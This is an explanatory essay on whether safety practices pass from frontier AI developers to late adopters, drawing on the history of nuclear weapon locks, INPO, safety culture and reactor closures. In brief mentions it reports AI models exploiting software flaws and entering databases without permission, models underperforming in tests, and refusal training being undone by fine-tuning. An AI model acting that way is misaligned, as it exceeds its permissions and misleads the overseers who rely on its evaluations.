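# Whether safety practices travel from frontier developers to late adopters of high-stakes AI

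## What it means for a safety practice to travel

The organisations that first build a dangerous technology usually also build its first safeguards. Others then build the same technology, sometimes within months, and may or may not adopt the safeguards. This question arose with nuclear weapons and then with power reactors, and it now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train the most capable models and a larger number follow close behind.

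A *safety practice* is a device, procedure, form of organisation or rule meant to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control. One example is testing a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. *High-stakes AI* is AI whose failure or misuse could do large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons, military use or loss of human control. It includes models that can break into computer systems unaided. Such models exist; *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and have got into outside databases without permission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a threshold for harm on this scale. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars'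 worth of property (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

A *frontier developer* is a company or state whose AI systems are among the most capable at a given time. One example is Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on 3 December 2026. SB 53 instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date, so the law also requires a yearly review of the definition.

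A *late adopter* is a company or state that gains a dangerous capability after others have built it and made safeguards for it. The Chinese company Moonshot is an example. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on the same measure, so a late adopter need not be poor or come from a country with weak institutions. A general score only approximates dangerous ability, and the lag varies by ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best downloadable model half a year or more behind the leaders in cyber skills. The true gaps may be wider because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, a late adopter can copy a filter within a few months, but that is very little time to build a safety department.

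### Devices, procedures, organisations and rules

A device is a physical object or piece of software that itself provides the protection. Examples are the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation, and a program that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. A procedure is a series of steps that people carry out, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. An organisation, in this sense, is an arrangement of people and authority, such as an internal panel that can stop a release over the objections of the sales staff. A rule sets out what people must or must not do, whether a legislature writes it or a company writes it for itself.

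Devices are the easiest of these to copy because most of the knowledge is already built into them. Someone can install a filter without knowing how to build one. Procedures depend more on the people who carry them out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they try, so two companies can follow the same manual and find different things. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down and instead pick up by working together.

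Organisations are even harder to copy. A newcomer can quickly reproduce the chart of a safety department, but the original works because managers accept its refusals and staff bring it bad news. Those habits make up a safety culture, in which people put safety before output. A filter threatens nobody's position, but a panel that can stop a launch takes authority away from whoever had it before, and that person may resist. Devices still need some organisation behind them, because attackers keep finding new ways past AI safeguards and a filter that nobody updates will soon work poorly.

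The text of a rule is far easier to copy than its enforcement. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Each state still needs officials who can judge whether a company's risk assessment is any good.

Some safeguards cannot travel yet because nobody has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' published safety policies, finds that developers can borrow security practices from ordinary cybersecurity but may need methods that do not yet exist to measure risk and decide how much to tolerate. The five frontier companies in the comparison also did not consistently outperform the others on governance, so a late adopter looking for a good organisation to copy may not find one among them.

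### Open weights, guardrails and safety frameworks

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights, known as *open weights*, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places of a September 2026 ranking and open ones in the next four. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's analysis came with the full recipe for the training data. Someone who downloads such a model gets its abilities at once, without the experience of building it.

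*Guardrails* are filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model, separate from its weights. One filter might block requests about nerve agents, while another checks the model's answers before users see them. Once a developer publishes the weights, no one can recall them, and the guardrails stay behind on the developer's machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. That training does travel in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo it with further training.

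A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, such as a promise to tighten security and monitoring if a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Some go further, such as Meta's, under which the company does not release a model that poses a "high" risk and stops developing one that poses a "critical" risk. A framework is therefore a rule, and it has no effect unless the company also has the procedures and devices needed to carry it out.

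### Four degrees of adoption

A newcomer can adopt a practice to four degrees. The practice is *known* when the newcomer's staff know that it exists and roughly how it works. It is *announced* when the newcomer has publicly promised to follow it, and *carried out* when people actually do it. It is *kept under pressure* when they continue even if that means delaying a launch, losing a contract or falling behind competitors. Sociologists use the term decoupling for announcing a practice without carrying it out. The degrees usually come in this order, but a military laboratory may carry out a practice without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that the laboratory neglects the practice.

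There is plenty of evidence that developers announce safety practices, but little about what they do beyond that. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks and no standard external audits. They also cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

How far a newcomer adopts a safety practice depends on whether it knows of the practice, wants it and is able to run it, and on whether someone checks. Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on research aims, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Running a practice takes money, computing power and, above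 all, skilled people. A regulator, an auditor, a large customer or an ally can do the checking.

In AI this last condition is often missing, even close to the frontier. Moses (2026) lists California's laws in a November forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and finds that none requires developers to undergo an audit or sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. SB 53 does prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, which gives an announcement some legal weight.

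An imaginary company trains a model six months behind the leaders and plans to sell access to it. Its engineers spend a few days reading the reports that frontier developers publish with their models, and learn how those developers test models before release for help with biological weapons. The company now knows the practice. Before a round of fundraising, it publishes a framework saying that it will test every new model and hold back any that gives novices real help until filters are in place. The company has now announced the practice, which took a web page and some lawyers' time.

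Running a test for dangerous biological capabilities costs more than committing to one, because the company needs biologists who can write dangerous questions and judge the answers, as well as people to attack the model over many rounds. An inexperienced team might run a multiple-choice quiz instead and sincerely believe it had tested the model, when it had adopted the practice only on paper. Bengio and colleagues warn that such quizzes often mismeasure the ability in question, and that models sometimes perform below their real ability in tests.

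Suppose, though, that the team does the work well, but the result is borderline ten days before launch and a rival has just released a similar model. The managers can delay and test again, launch now and add the filters later, or decide that the threshold was too strict and raise it. Only the delay would follow the practice despite the pressure, and an outsider may have no way to tell a sound threshold from one that was raised last week. SB 53 would help a little, since a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But "large" means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the imaginary company may well fall below that. If it had planned to publish the weights, adding filters later would not work, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without them.

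### The hopeful argument and the worried one

There are two opposite starting points for thinking about latecomers, and each has some force. The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Latecomers get the knowledge almost free, because the pioneers have already paid to find out which safeguards work.
2. They can learn from other people's accidents without having their own.
3. They want control of their own systems. No government wants a weapon that goes off without orders, and no company wants a model that breaks into its own servers.
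4. Those who know of a practice and want it will generally carry it out.

So latecomers should be at least as safe as the pioneers were at the same stage.

The claim about free knowledge is true of what the pioneers have written down, but not of their tacit knowledge. Developers can learn from others' accidents only if someone reports them. In California, developers must report critical incidents to the state, but SB 53 exempts those reports from the public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The wish for control is a strong motive when the system endangers its owner, but a much weaker one when a customer misuses the system and harms strangers. A good deal of AI safety work concerns that kind of misuse.

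People were debating whether wanting safety leads to practising it well before today's AI systems. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared", because states would be under such strong pressure to behave rationally that they would do so. His opponent Scott Sagan replied that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" control the weapons, so a state can sincerely want safe weapons and still fail to run them safely.

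The worried argument starts from the latecomer's position:

1. Latecomers are behind, so every week they spend on testing costs them ground they do not have.
2. They have weaker regulators and face less scrutiny from outside.
3. They gain most from cutting corners, because a skipped safeguard may decide whether they catch up at all.
4. Managers and officials act on such incentives.

So latecomers will let safeguards go when these become expensive.

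The first of these claims has support. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that governments may face a similar choice. But leaders face this pressure too. A developer that leads by 64 days also has little room for delay, and it could lose its lead.

Weaker oversight is partly deliberate policy. In SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, while acknowledging that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that developers of less capable models may also face less pressure to document how they manage risk. But companies outside the leading five received some of the best scores on particular criteria in that comparison, which is evidence against latecomers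 doing worse across the board. How much a developer gains by skipping a safety practice depends on the time and resources the practice requires. Skipping two months of testing might make a real difference to a company trying to catch up, but removing a filter that uses few resources rarely would.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different safeguards and different degrees of adoption. A late adopter could keep a lock that protects it from its own subordinates and drop a test that mainly protects foreigners. Deciding between the arguments requires cases in which a late adopter knew of a safeguard, could use it, and then had a strong reason to give it up.

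## 1960 to 1987: the United States shares the idea of nuclear weapon locks

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons, is the most favorable case for the argument that safety practices spread to late adopters, because it is a device and it protects its owner's control. The United States developed such locks around 1960 and soon let the Soviet Union know about them, half a century before anyone called for a "PAL for AI".

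### Weapons on allied runways

By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, many of them for use by the forces of its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance. In principle, Americans kept control of each weapon until the order to use it. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined a team of inspectors who went to see how this control worked in practice. Accounts vary slightly, but the inspectors found an aircraft on a runway in Germany or Turkey, ready for take-off with live nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

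American officers were a worry too. General Horace Wade later recalled fearing that his superior Thomas Power, who headed Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles, "was not stable" and could in some conditions launch the force himself. A third danger was that someone might seize the weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a task force under General Partridge reviewed the weapons in Europe. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reports that the task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing those meant for allied forces.

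The military did not want locks. Commanders feared losing their independence, and they worried that a lock might jam or a code might not arrive during a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that one device could not make the weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they put readiness first. President Kennedy nevertheless stopped sending more weapons to the allies while his staff studied the problem, and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, hurried to finish a coded lock. It was first called the "proscribed" (in some accounts "prescribed") action link. The word was later changed to "permissive" so that the name would sound less like a prohibition to the officers who would have to use the lock.

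In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent the president a memorandum on what a lock could achieve. A lock might stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, or keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle. The hardest aim was to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that took it by force. Wiesner warned that no available lock could fully do that, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

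Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, and would have cost about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June, when he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It covered every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner expected the work to last until August 1964, so the September 1962 completion date given in some accounts can hardly be right. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

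### From a combination lock to a weapon that disables itself

A PAL lets people hold a weapon without being able to use it. In a 1961 design, engineers proposed burying a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon and running a cable from it to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until the right code came through the cable. A crew could guard, move and load the weapon for years without the code, which a higher headquarters would send when it wanted the weapon ready. The lock does little against accidents such as fires and crashes. Other parts protect against those, such as sensors that block arming until they detect the acceleration of a real missile flight.

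The Category A lock, for missiles, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable box. Category B was a similar lock for bombs that let aircrew enter the code from the cockpit. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so later models of Category B limited the number of tries. Category D accepted several six-digit codes, some for unlocking chosen groups of weapons and others for training or disabling the weapon. Category F used a twelve-digit code and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries.

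Designers worried more about an intruder bypassing the lock than about one guessing the code. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory stopped trying to devise an indestructible lock and worked instead on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked, and Categories D and F used it. A newspaper article is enough to explain a coded switch, but to copy this protection another country would need to know how it was built into the weapon, and weapon designs are among the things governments are least willing to share.

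Someone has to hold the combination to a weapon's lock. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer who guarded the weapon in the field, and that if that officer held it, the weapon would be exactly as ready as it had been without a lock. He meant this to reassure the military, but it also meant that a commander could obey the order to install locks and give up almost no freedom to fire.

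### The idea reaches Moscow

Most of what the Soviet Union learned about the locks came through open or semi-open channels. In 1961, press articles described them and Sandia showed a prototype at hearings in Congress. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about them at a conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The locks came up again in 1963 at a briefing in Chicago and at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The channels also included a film on the two-man rule, which forbids anyone to handle a nuclear weapon alone.

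A Soviet engineer who followed all of this would have learned what the lock was for, that the Americans thought it practical, and that they were paying to install it. The engineer would not have had a drawing, but for the earliest locks this knowledge may have been enough. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that simple safeguards can pass between rivals as ideas alone, while complex ones require trust. The two-man rule is a procedure that film can show well, since viewers can see where each person stands and what each one does.

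Those in the Kennedy administration who favoured sharing appealed to American self-interest. An unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans, so locks on Soviet missiles would protect American cities as well as Soviet leaders' control over their weapons. Others objected out of a habit of secrecy, and because Soviet leaders who trusted their weapons more might put them on higher alert by moving warheads from storage to the troops. More weapons would then be ready to fire, even though each one was safer.

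The objection had a precedent in the United States, where the military came to accept locks partly because they made it possible to scatter weapons across Europe in a crisis, making them harder to find in a surprise attack, without losing control of them. The evidence that locks had a similar effect in the Soviet Union is much weaker. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes an arsenal that at first hardly needed locks. Specialist crews kept the warheads in separate stores, under the nuclear industry for the first decade and from 1958 under a dedicated directorate of the defence ministry, and the early missiles stood on duty without warheads. Only the navy handed weapons over to its crews, when a ship went to sea. That changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed missiles in silos that could stay ready for long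 periods, and the missile crews took custody of armed weapons. Podvig connects the change with the new missiles and dates the first Soviet locks only as "much later" than the early weapons. The better missiles are enough to explain the higher alert.

### Whether the Soviets copied it

The firmest evidence that the Soviet Union installed locks comes from a Senate hearing in September 1991, a month after the failed coup against President Gorbachev. Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, testified alongside Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command. They told senators that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). American submarine missiles had no such locks. Blair called the Soviet safeguards "much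 more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* likewise describes "enabling" codes that operators had to type into control systems, in some cases at the launch site, before a missile could fly.

Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, gives a different account in his memoir *At the Abyss*. He writes that the Soviets were not interested when the Americans approached them about locks in 1971, and that they relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people". Reed and the 1991 witnesses could both be partly right if the locks came after 1971, or if the Soviets declined American hardware because they were developing their own. Pavlov's testimony deserves more weight on what existed in 1991 because he knew the system from the inside, but it is little help in establishing when the locks arrived or where the idea came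 from.

This record contains no evidence that a Soviet designer took the idea from McNaughton's speech or from a Pugwash colleague. Podvig's account suggests a domestic motive. In the late 1960s the Soviet leadership adopted a strategy of riding out an attack and then retaliating, which required a command system that could both deliver an order and block a false one. The designers considered how many people should take part in a launch decision, and they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers with that target could have come up with a coded lock on their own.

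Where each country put its locks also suggests that the two reasoned separately. The United States began with battlefield weapons in Europe, where foreign troops stood next to them, and left its submarines without locks. The Soviet Union locked its long-range missiles, including those on submarines, while Pavlov told the senators that its 15,000 or so smaller battlefield weapons had fewer locks and worried him more. A country copying the American programme would probably have started where the Americans did. The sharing may still have mattered, by showing that a lock was feasible and that a rival took the matter seriously. On the scale of adoption, the Soviet Union very probably knew of the practice by 1963 and was carrying it out by 1991, but it is unclear how much the first caused the second. Design papers from the Soviet bureaus of the 1960s could answer that question.

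The coup tested the Soviet controls. Pavlov said that its leaders could not have fired the long-range missiles. Mikhail Moiseyev, then chief of the General Staff, said afterwards that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, so a stolen set would have been useless. But Blair told the senators that the heads of the navy, the air force and the rocket forces had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters, and he found it "unsettling" that so much depended on three individuals.

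### Twenty questions with the French

The United States gave France more than the idea of locks. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and in 1966 President de Gaulle had taken its forces out of NATO's joint command. President Nixon decided that a stronger French arsenal would serve American interests, but the Atomic Energy Act in practice allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with Britain.

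The Americans got around this through "negative guidance". French scientists described their work, including their own locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track but never handed over a design. The Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman made the arrangement public in 1989 in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, calling it covert and almost certainly illegal. In reply, the Bush administration confirmed that the United States had discreetly shared nuclear weapons information with France since 1972 but denied that this was covert or unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. It cited a 1961 agreement with France and a 1985 amendment that allowed exchanges on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities.

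Ullman had relied on interviews with former officials. According to History News Network, declassified papers later supported the core of his account but dated the start of the events to 1970–71 rather than 1973. Tertrais, in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, finds that the papers confirm the American side's negative guidance, which the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had already mentioned in his memoirs.

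The United States and France discussed nuclear safety from early on. Rogers (1971), in *Military Relations with France*, sent the Paris embassy the text of a letter in which Foster, a Pentagon official, discussed exchanging nuclear safety information with Blancard, on the French side, including specific procedures and systems. Three years later Walsh (1974), in *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program*, summarized the safety talks and American help for French ballistic missiles, and suggested ways to expand both. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* extended the cooperation to underground testing, partly to persuade the French to stop testing in the atmosphere. It allowed officials to disclose information classified up to Secret but excluded Restricted Data, the legal category that covers weapon design.

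This exchange was better suited than a speech to sharing a complicated device, partly because American and French technicians met several times a year and had the chance to pass on some tacit knowledge. Under negative guidance, the French had to present a serious design before the Americans could tell them it was wrong, so a country without its own weapon engineers would have gained nothing. The Americans also combined safety assistance with help that made French missiles more effective, so a government that wanted to spread only the safeguards could not have copied the arrangement unchanged.

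France seems to have ended up with locks. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) lists it with the United States and Russia as a country where the head of government must supply a code before anyone can arm the weapons. It is harder to say how much of the French system came from American hints, because under negative guidance the French did the designing.

### Britain's bicycle key

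Closeness to the United States, which invented the locks, did not ensure adoption. Britain did not have them before France, although the British and American governments routinely exchanged weapon designs. Kennedy's 1962 order covered American weapons on British soil, including those for British delivery systems, so British officers had good reason to know what a permissive action link (PAL) was.

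Yet the Royal Air Force kept its own nuclear bombs without coded locks until it retired them in the late 1990s. Jones (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, reported for the BBC that crews armed the bombs by turning a bicycle lock key. Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, quotes the BBC's description of the other steps: someone opened a panel with a thumbnail or a coin, put the key into the arming switch and turned it 90 degrees, with no code and no second key. According to Jones, officials in Whitehall had proposed permissive action links (PALs), but the military had resisted them.

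The defence ministry responded by defending its safeguards for political control as a whole, which is compatible with everything the BBC had reported about the bomb. Schneier, a security specialist, adds that most of the protection was procedural. Guards, orders and discipline were there to prevent misuse of the key, and in Britain they seem to have worked. British submarines also rely on procedure. Allison confirms in *Britain has full operational control over Trident* that the Trident missiles have no PALs and that the system relies on the naval chain of command, headed by the prime minister.

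So Britain knew about the locks and could have adopted them, but chose to trust its officers. This is partly excusable for submarines, because a crew at sea may be out of contact when it needs a code, and foreign troops are unlikely to get aboard. Neither reason applies to a bomb on an airfield, which is much easier to reach.

### The inventor drags its feet

The American record is not much better. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many American battlefield weapons still had no PALs. Some military commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. Fitting the rest took two more years, and a weapon counted as fitted even if its lock was rudimentary. In 1962 Wiesner had recommended mechanical combination locks as an interim measure for bombs and shells that could not easily take electronic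 ones. By the count of the political scientists Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. The last of these locks went out of use in 1987, 25 years after Kennedy's order.

The order also did not cover weapons outside the NATO commands, where officers who disliked locks had more say. The best-known story is about the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos across the American plains. Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, said that Strategic Air Command feared it might not have the unlock codes when it needed them, so it set the code in every launch centre to eight zeros. He said that until 1977, crews following the launch checklist had to confirm that the dials were set to zero.

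The Air Force denied Blair's account to the House Armed Services Committee, writing that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014. This could mean only that the code was never used to fire a missile in war, which would be true even if Blair was right, because no Minuteman has ever been fired in war. On a broader reading, the statement contradicts him. A copy of the checklist from before 1977 would settle the question, but none has turned up. Blair's account is more specific than the denial, and he had worked in the launch centres, but it is still one man's testimony against the Air Force's.

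If Blair was right, Strategic Air Command had installed the lock and then given every launch crew the combination, much as Wiesner had said a commander could. A crew that wanted to launch without orders would have found the lock already open.

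## 1979 to 2020: reactor safety culture spreads after accidents

A power reactor depends on people far more than a coded lock does, because several hundred of them have to run and repair it for decades. Civil nuclear power also spread to more than thirty countries, most of which bought technology designed elsewhere. The industry's safety practices changed mainly after accidents, beginning with one in Pennsylvania in 1979.

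### Three Mile Island and the utilities' own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island. Cooling water escaped, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake but caught it. Some of the manufacturer's engineers wanted to warn other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

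The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had traditionally left the management of plants to their owners, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The owners had taken the regulator's approval as proof of safety. One of them admitted at an early meeting, whose transcript the NRC keeps, that "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation". In the spring of 1979 the owners began planning a body to correct this, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta that December.

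The utilities funded and oversaw INPO but gave it enough authority to put pressure on any one of them, an arrangement that the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unique. They accepted it because they expected another accident at any plant to hurt them all. Joseph Rees named *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the change, after that feeling.

INPO evaluates plants against written performance objectives. Utilities help to draft these but INPO decides, according to a presentation at the Washington think tank CSIS. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team combines INPO staff with engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room and who take good ideas home. They watch people work as well as reading the paperwork, and they record any large enough gap as an "area for improvement"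 for the plant to correct. Between visits, INPO follows data on equipment, power output and unusual events. A station with three reactors can compare them with one another and with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO's reports are confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but also keeps the neighbours of a badly run plant from learning about it. However, INPO grades each plant and shows the heads of the utilities a list from best to worst at a yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. They must attend the meeting on evaluations, and those with poor plants have to explain to the others what is wrong and how they will fix it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful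 for Oil Industry* (2010). The embarrassment falls on the person who controls the budget, whereas a regulator's fine may be left to the legal department.

Some members resisted INPO during its first five years. According to the CSIS presentation, the industry responded with a review by senior executives, who gave INPO more authority. If a plant still does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board. It did this with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the NRC shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988 it sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had helped to remove managers whom the NRC could not simply dismiss, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

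INPO's grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance and how much cover it can get. Jack Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He traces the institute's origin to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the owners of all reactors contribute to the damages after an accident at any of them. But in 1979 an owner contributed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, a small sum compared with the price of a reactor. The fear that a second accident would end public tolerance of nuclear power was probably a stronger motive for founding INPO.

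According to federal energy statistics, American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by about 2000. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, although frequent shutdowns are often a sign of poor maintenance.

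It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities, the NRC and risk-based regulation in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). The largest rise in output came in the 1990s, when newly opened electricity markets rewarded owners for every extra hour of operation and stronger companies began buying weaker plants. Every American utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare.

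INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run several weeks past the date by which the regulator wanted an inspection. Even after more than twenty years of INPO visits, the plant had put production first when an inspection would have cost it money. INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004, using a term that came from the response to the much worse accident at Chernobyl.

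### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine ran a test with several safety systems switched off and the reactor in an unstable state. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Soviet engineers had observed this fault in 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other plants about it and promised restrictions on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never imposed them.

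The term *safety culture* first appeared in a 1986 report on Chernobyl by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). People used it freely for the next five years without agreeing on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". It added that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

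Almost any manager could claim to meet that definition, and the group predicted that all of them would say, "But this is what we do already". It therefore listed signs that a visitor could look for, such as a written policy that puts safety ahead of production schedules, a safety unit that reports to senior management, and enough experienced staff to do the work without haste. An appendix contains questions that an organisation can ask itself, though complacent managers will probably not examine themselves critically.

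The 1986 report that introduced the term "safety culture" relied on Soviet testimony that put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. In 1992 the advisory group revised its account to give more weight to the reactor's design, including flaws in the control rods that better attitudes among the operators would not have corrected.

### Peer review between countries

In May 1989 operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which took INPO's methods abroad. Its members exchange incident reports and send teams to review one another's plants. This let Soviet and Western engineers visit each other's control rooms when their governments were only beginning to cooperate. WANO can expect its members to accept reviews, which it made more frequent after 2011, but it cannot fine an operator or order a reactor to close.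 Peer pressure could also do little for plants in the former Soviet Union whose managers accepted the criticism but had no money for repairs.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994, applies to governments. Each party must have a licensing system and a regulator effectively separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. If a party cannot bring an unsafe plant up to standard, it must close the plant as soon as practicable, though it may consider its energy needs when choosing the date. Every three years the parties report on themselves and question one another about the reports. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, and each state judges the safety of its own plants. Switzerland later proposed an amendment that would have pushed owners of old reactors towards the standards for new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and at a conference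 in February 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

A government could join the convention and invite a review of its regulator yet change little. Japan was a party and invited a review team in 2007. The IAEA (2007) noted in its report on the visit that the parties had acknowledged the importance of such reviews in 2005. Yet Japan's regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident.

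### Closing reactors to join the European Union

Outsiders had much more power over Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, because all three wanted to join the European Union. Lithuania had two large Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina. Bulgaria had four early Soviet pressurised-water reactors at Kozloduy and Slovakia had two at Bohunice, and none of the six had the strong containment buildings standard in the West. From 1992 Western governments offered money and advice to make such plants safer and urged their owners to close them. The owners generally took the help and kept the reactors running. In 1999 the EU made firm closure dates a condition of entry, and all three governments agreed.

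Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia kept to the closure dates even when doing so was difficult. Bulgaria closed two reactors at the end of 2002 and the other two on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined the EU. Ignalina was producing most of Lithuania's electricity, and in a 2008 referendum nearly nine in ten of those who voted wanted to keep it open longer, although turnout was too low for the result to count. Lithuania closed the second reactor on schedule at the end of 2009. Slovakia faced the hardest test when it lost its supply of Russian gas within days of closing its second reactor at the end of 2008. The government announced that it would restart the reactor but never did. The European Court of Auditors put the EU's financial support for the three closure programmes at about €3.8 billion up to 2020.

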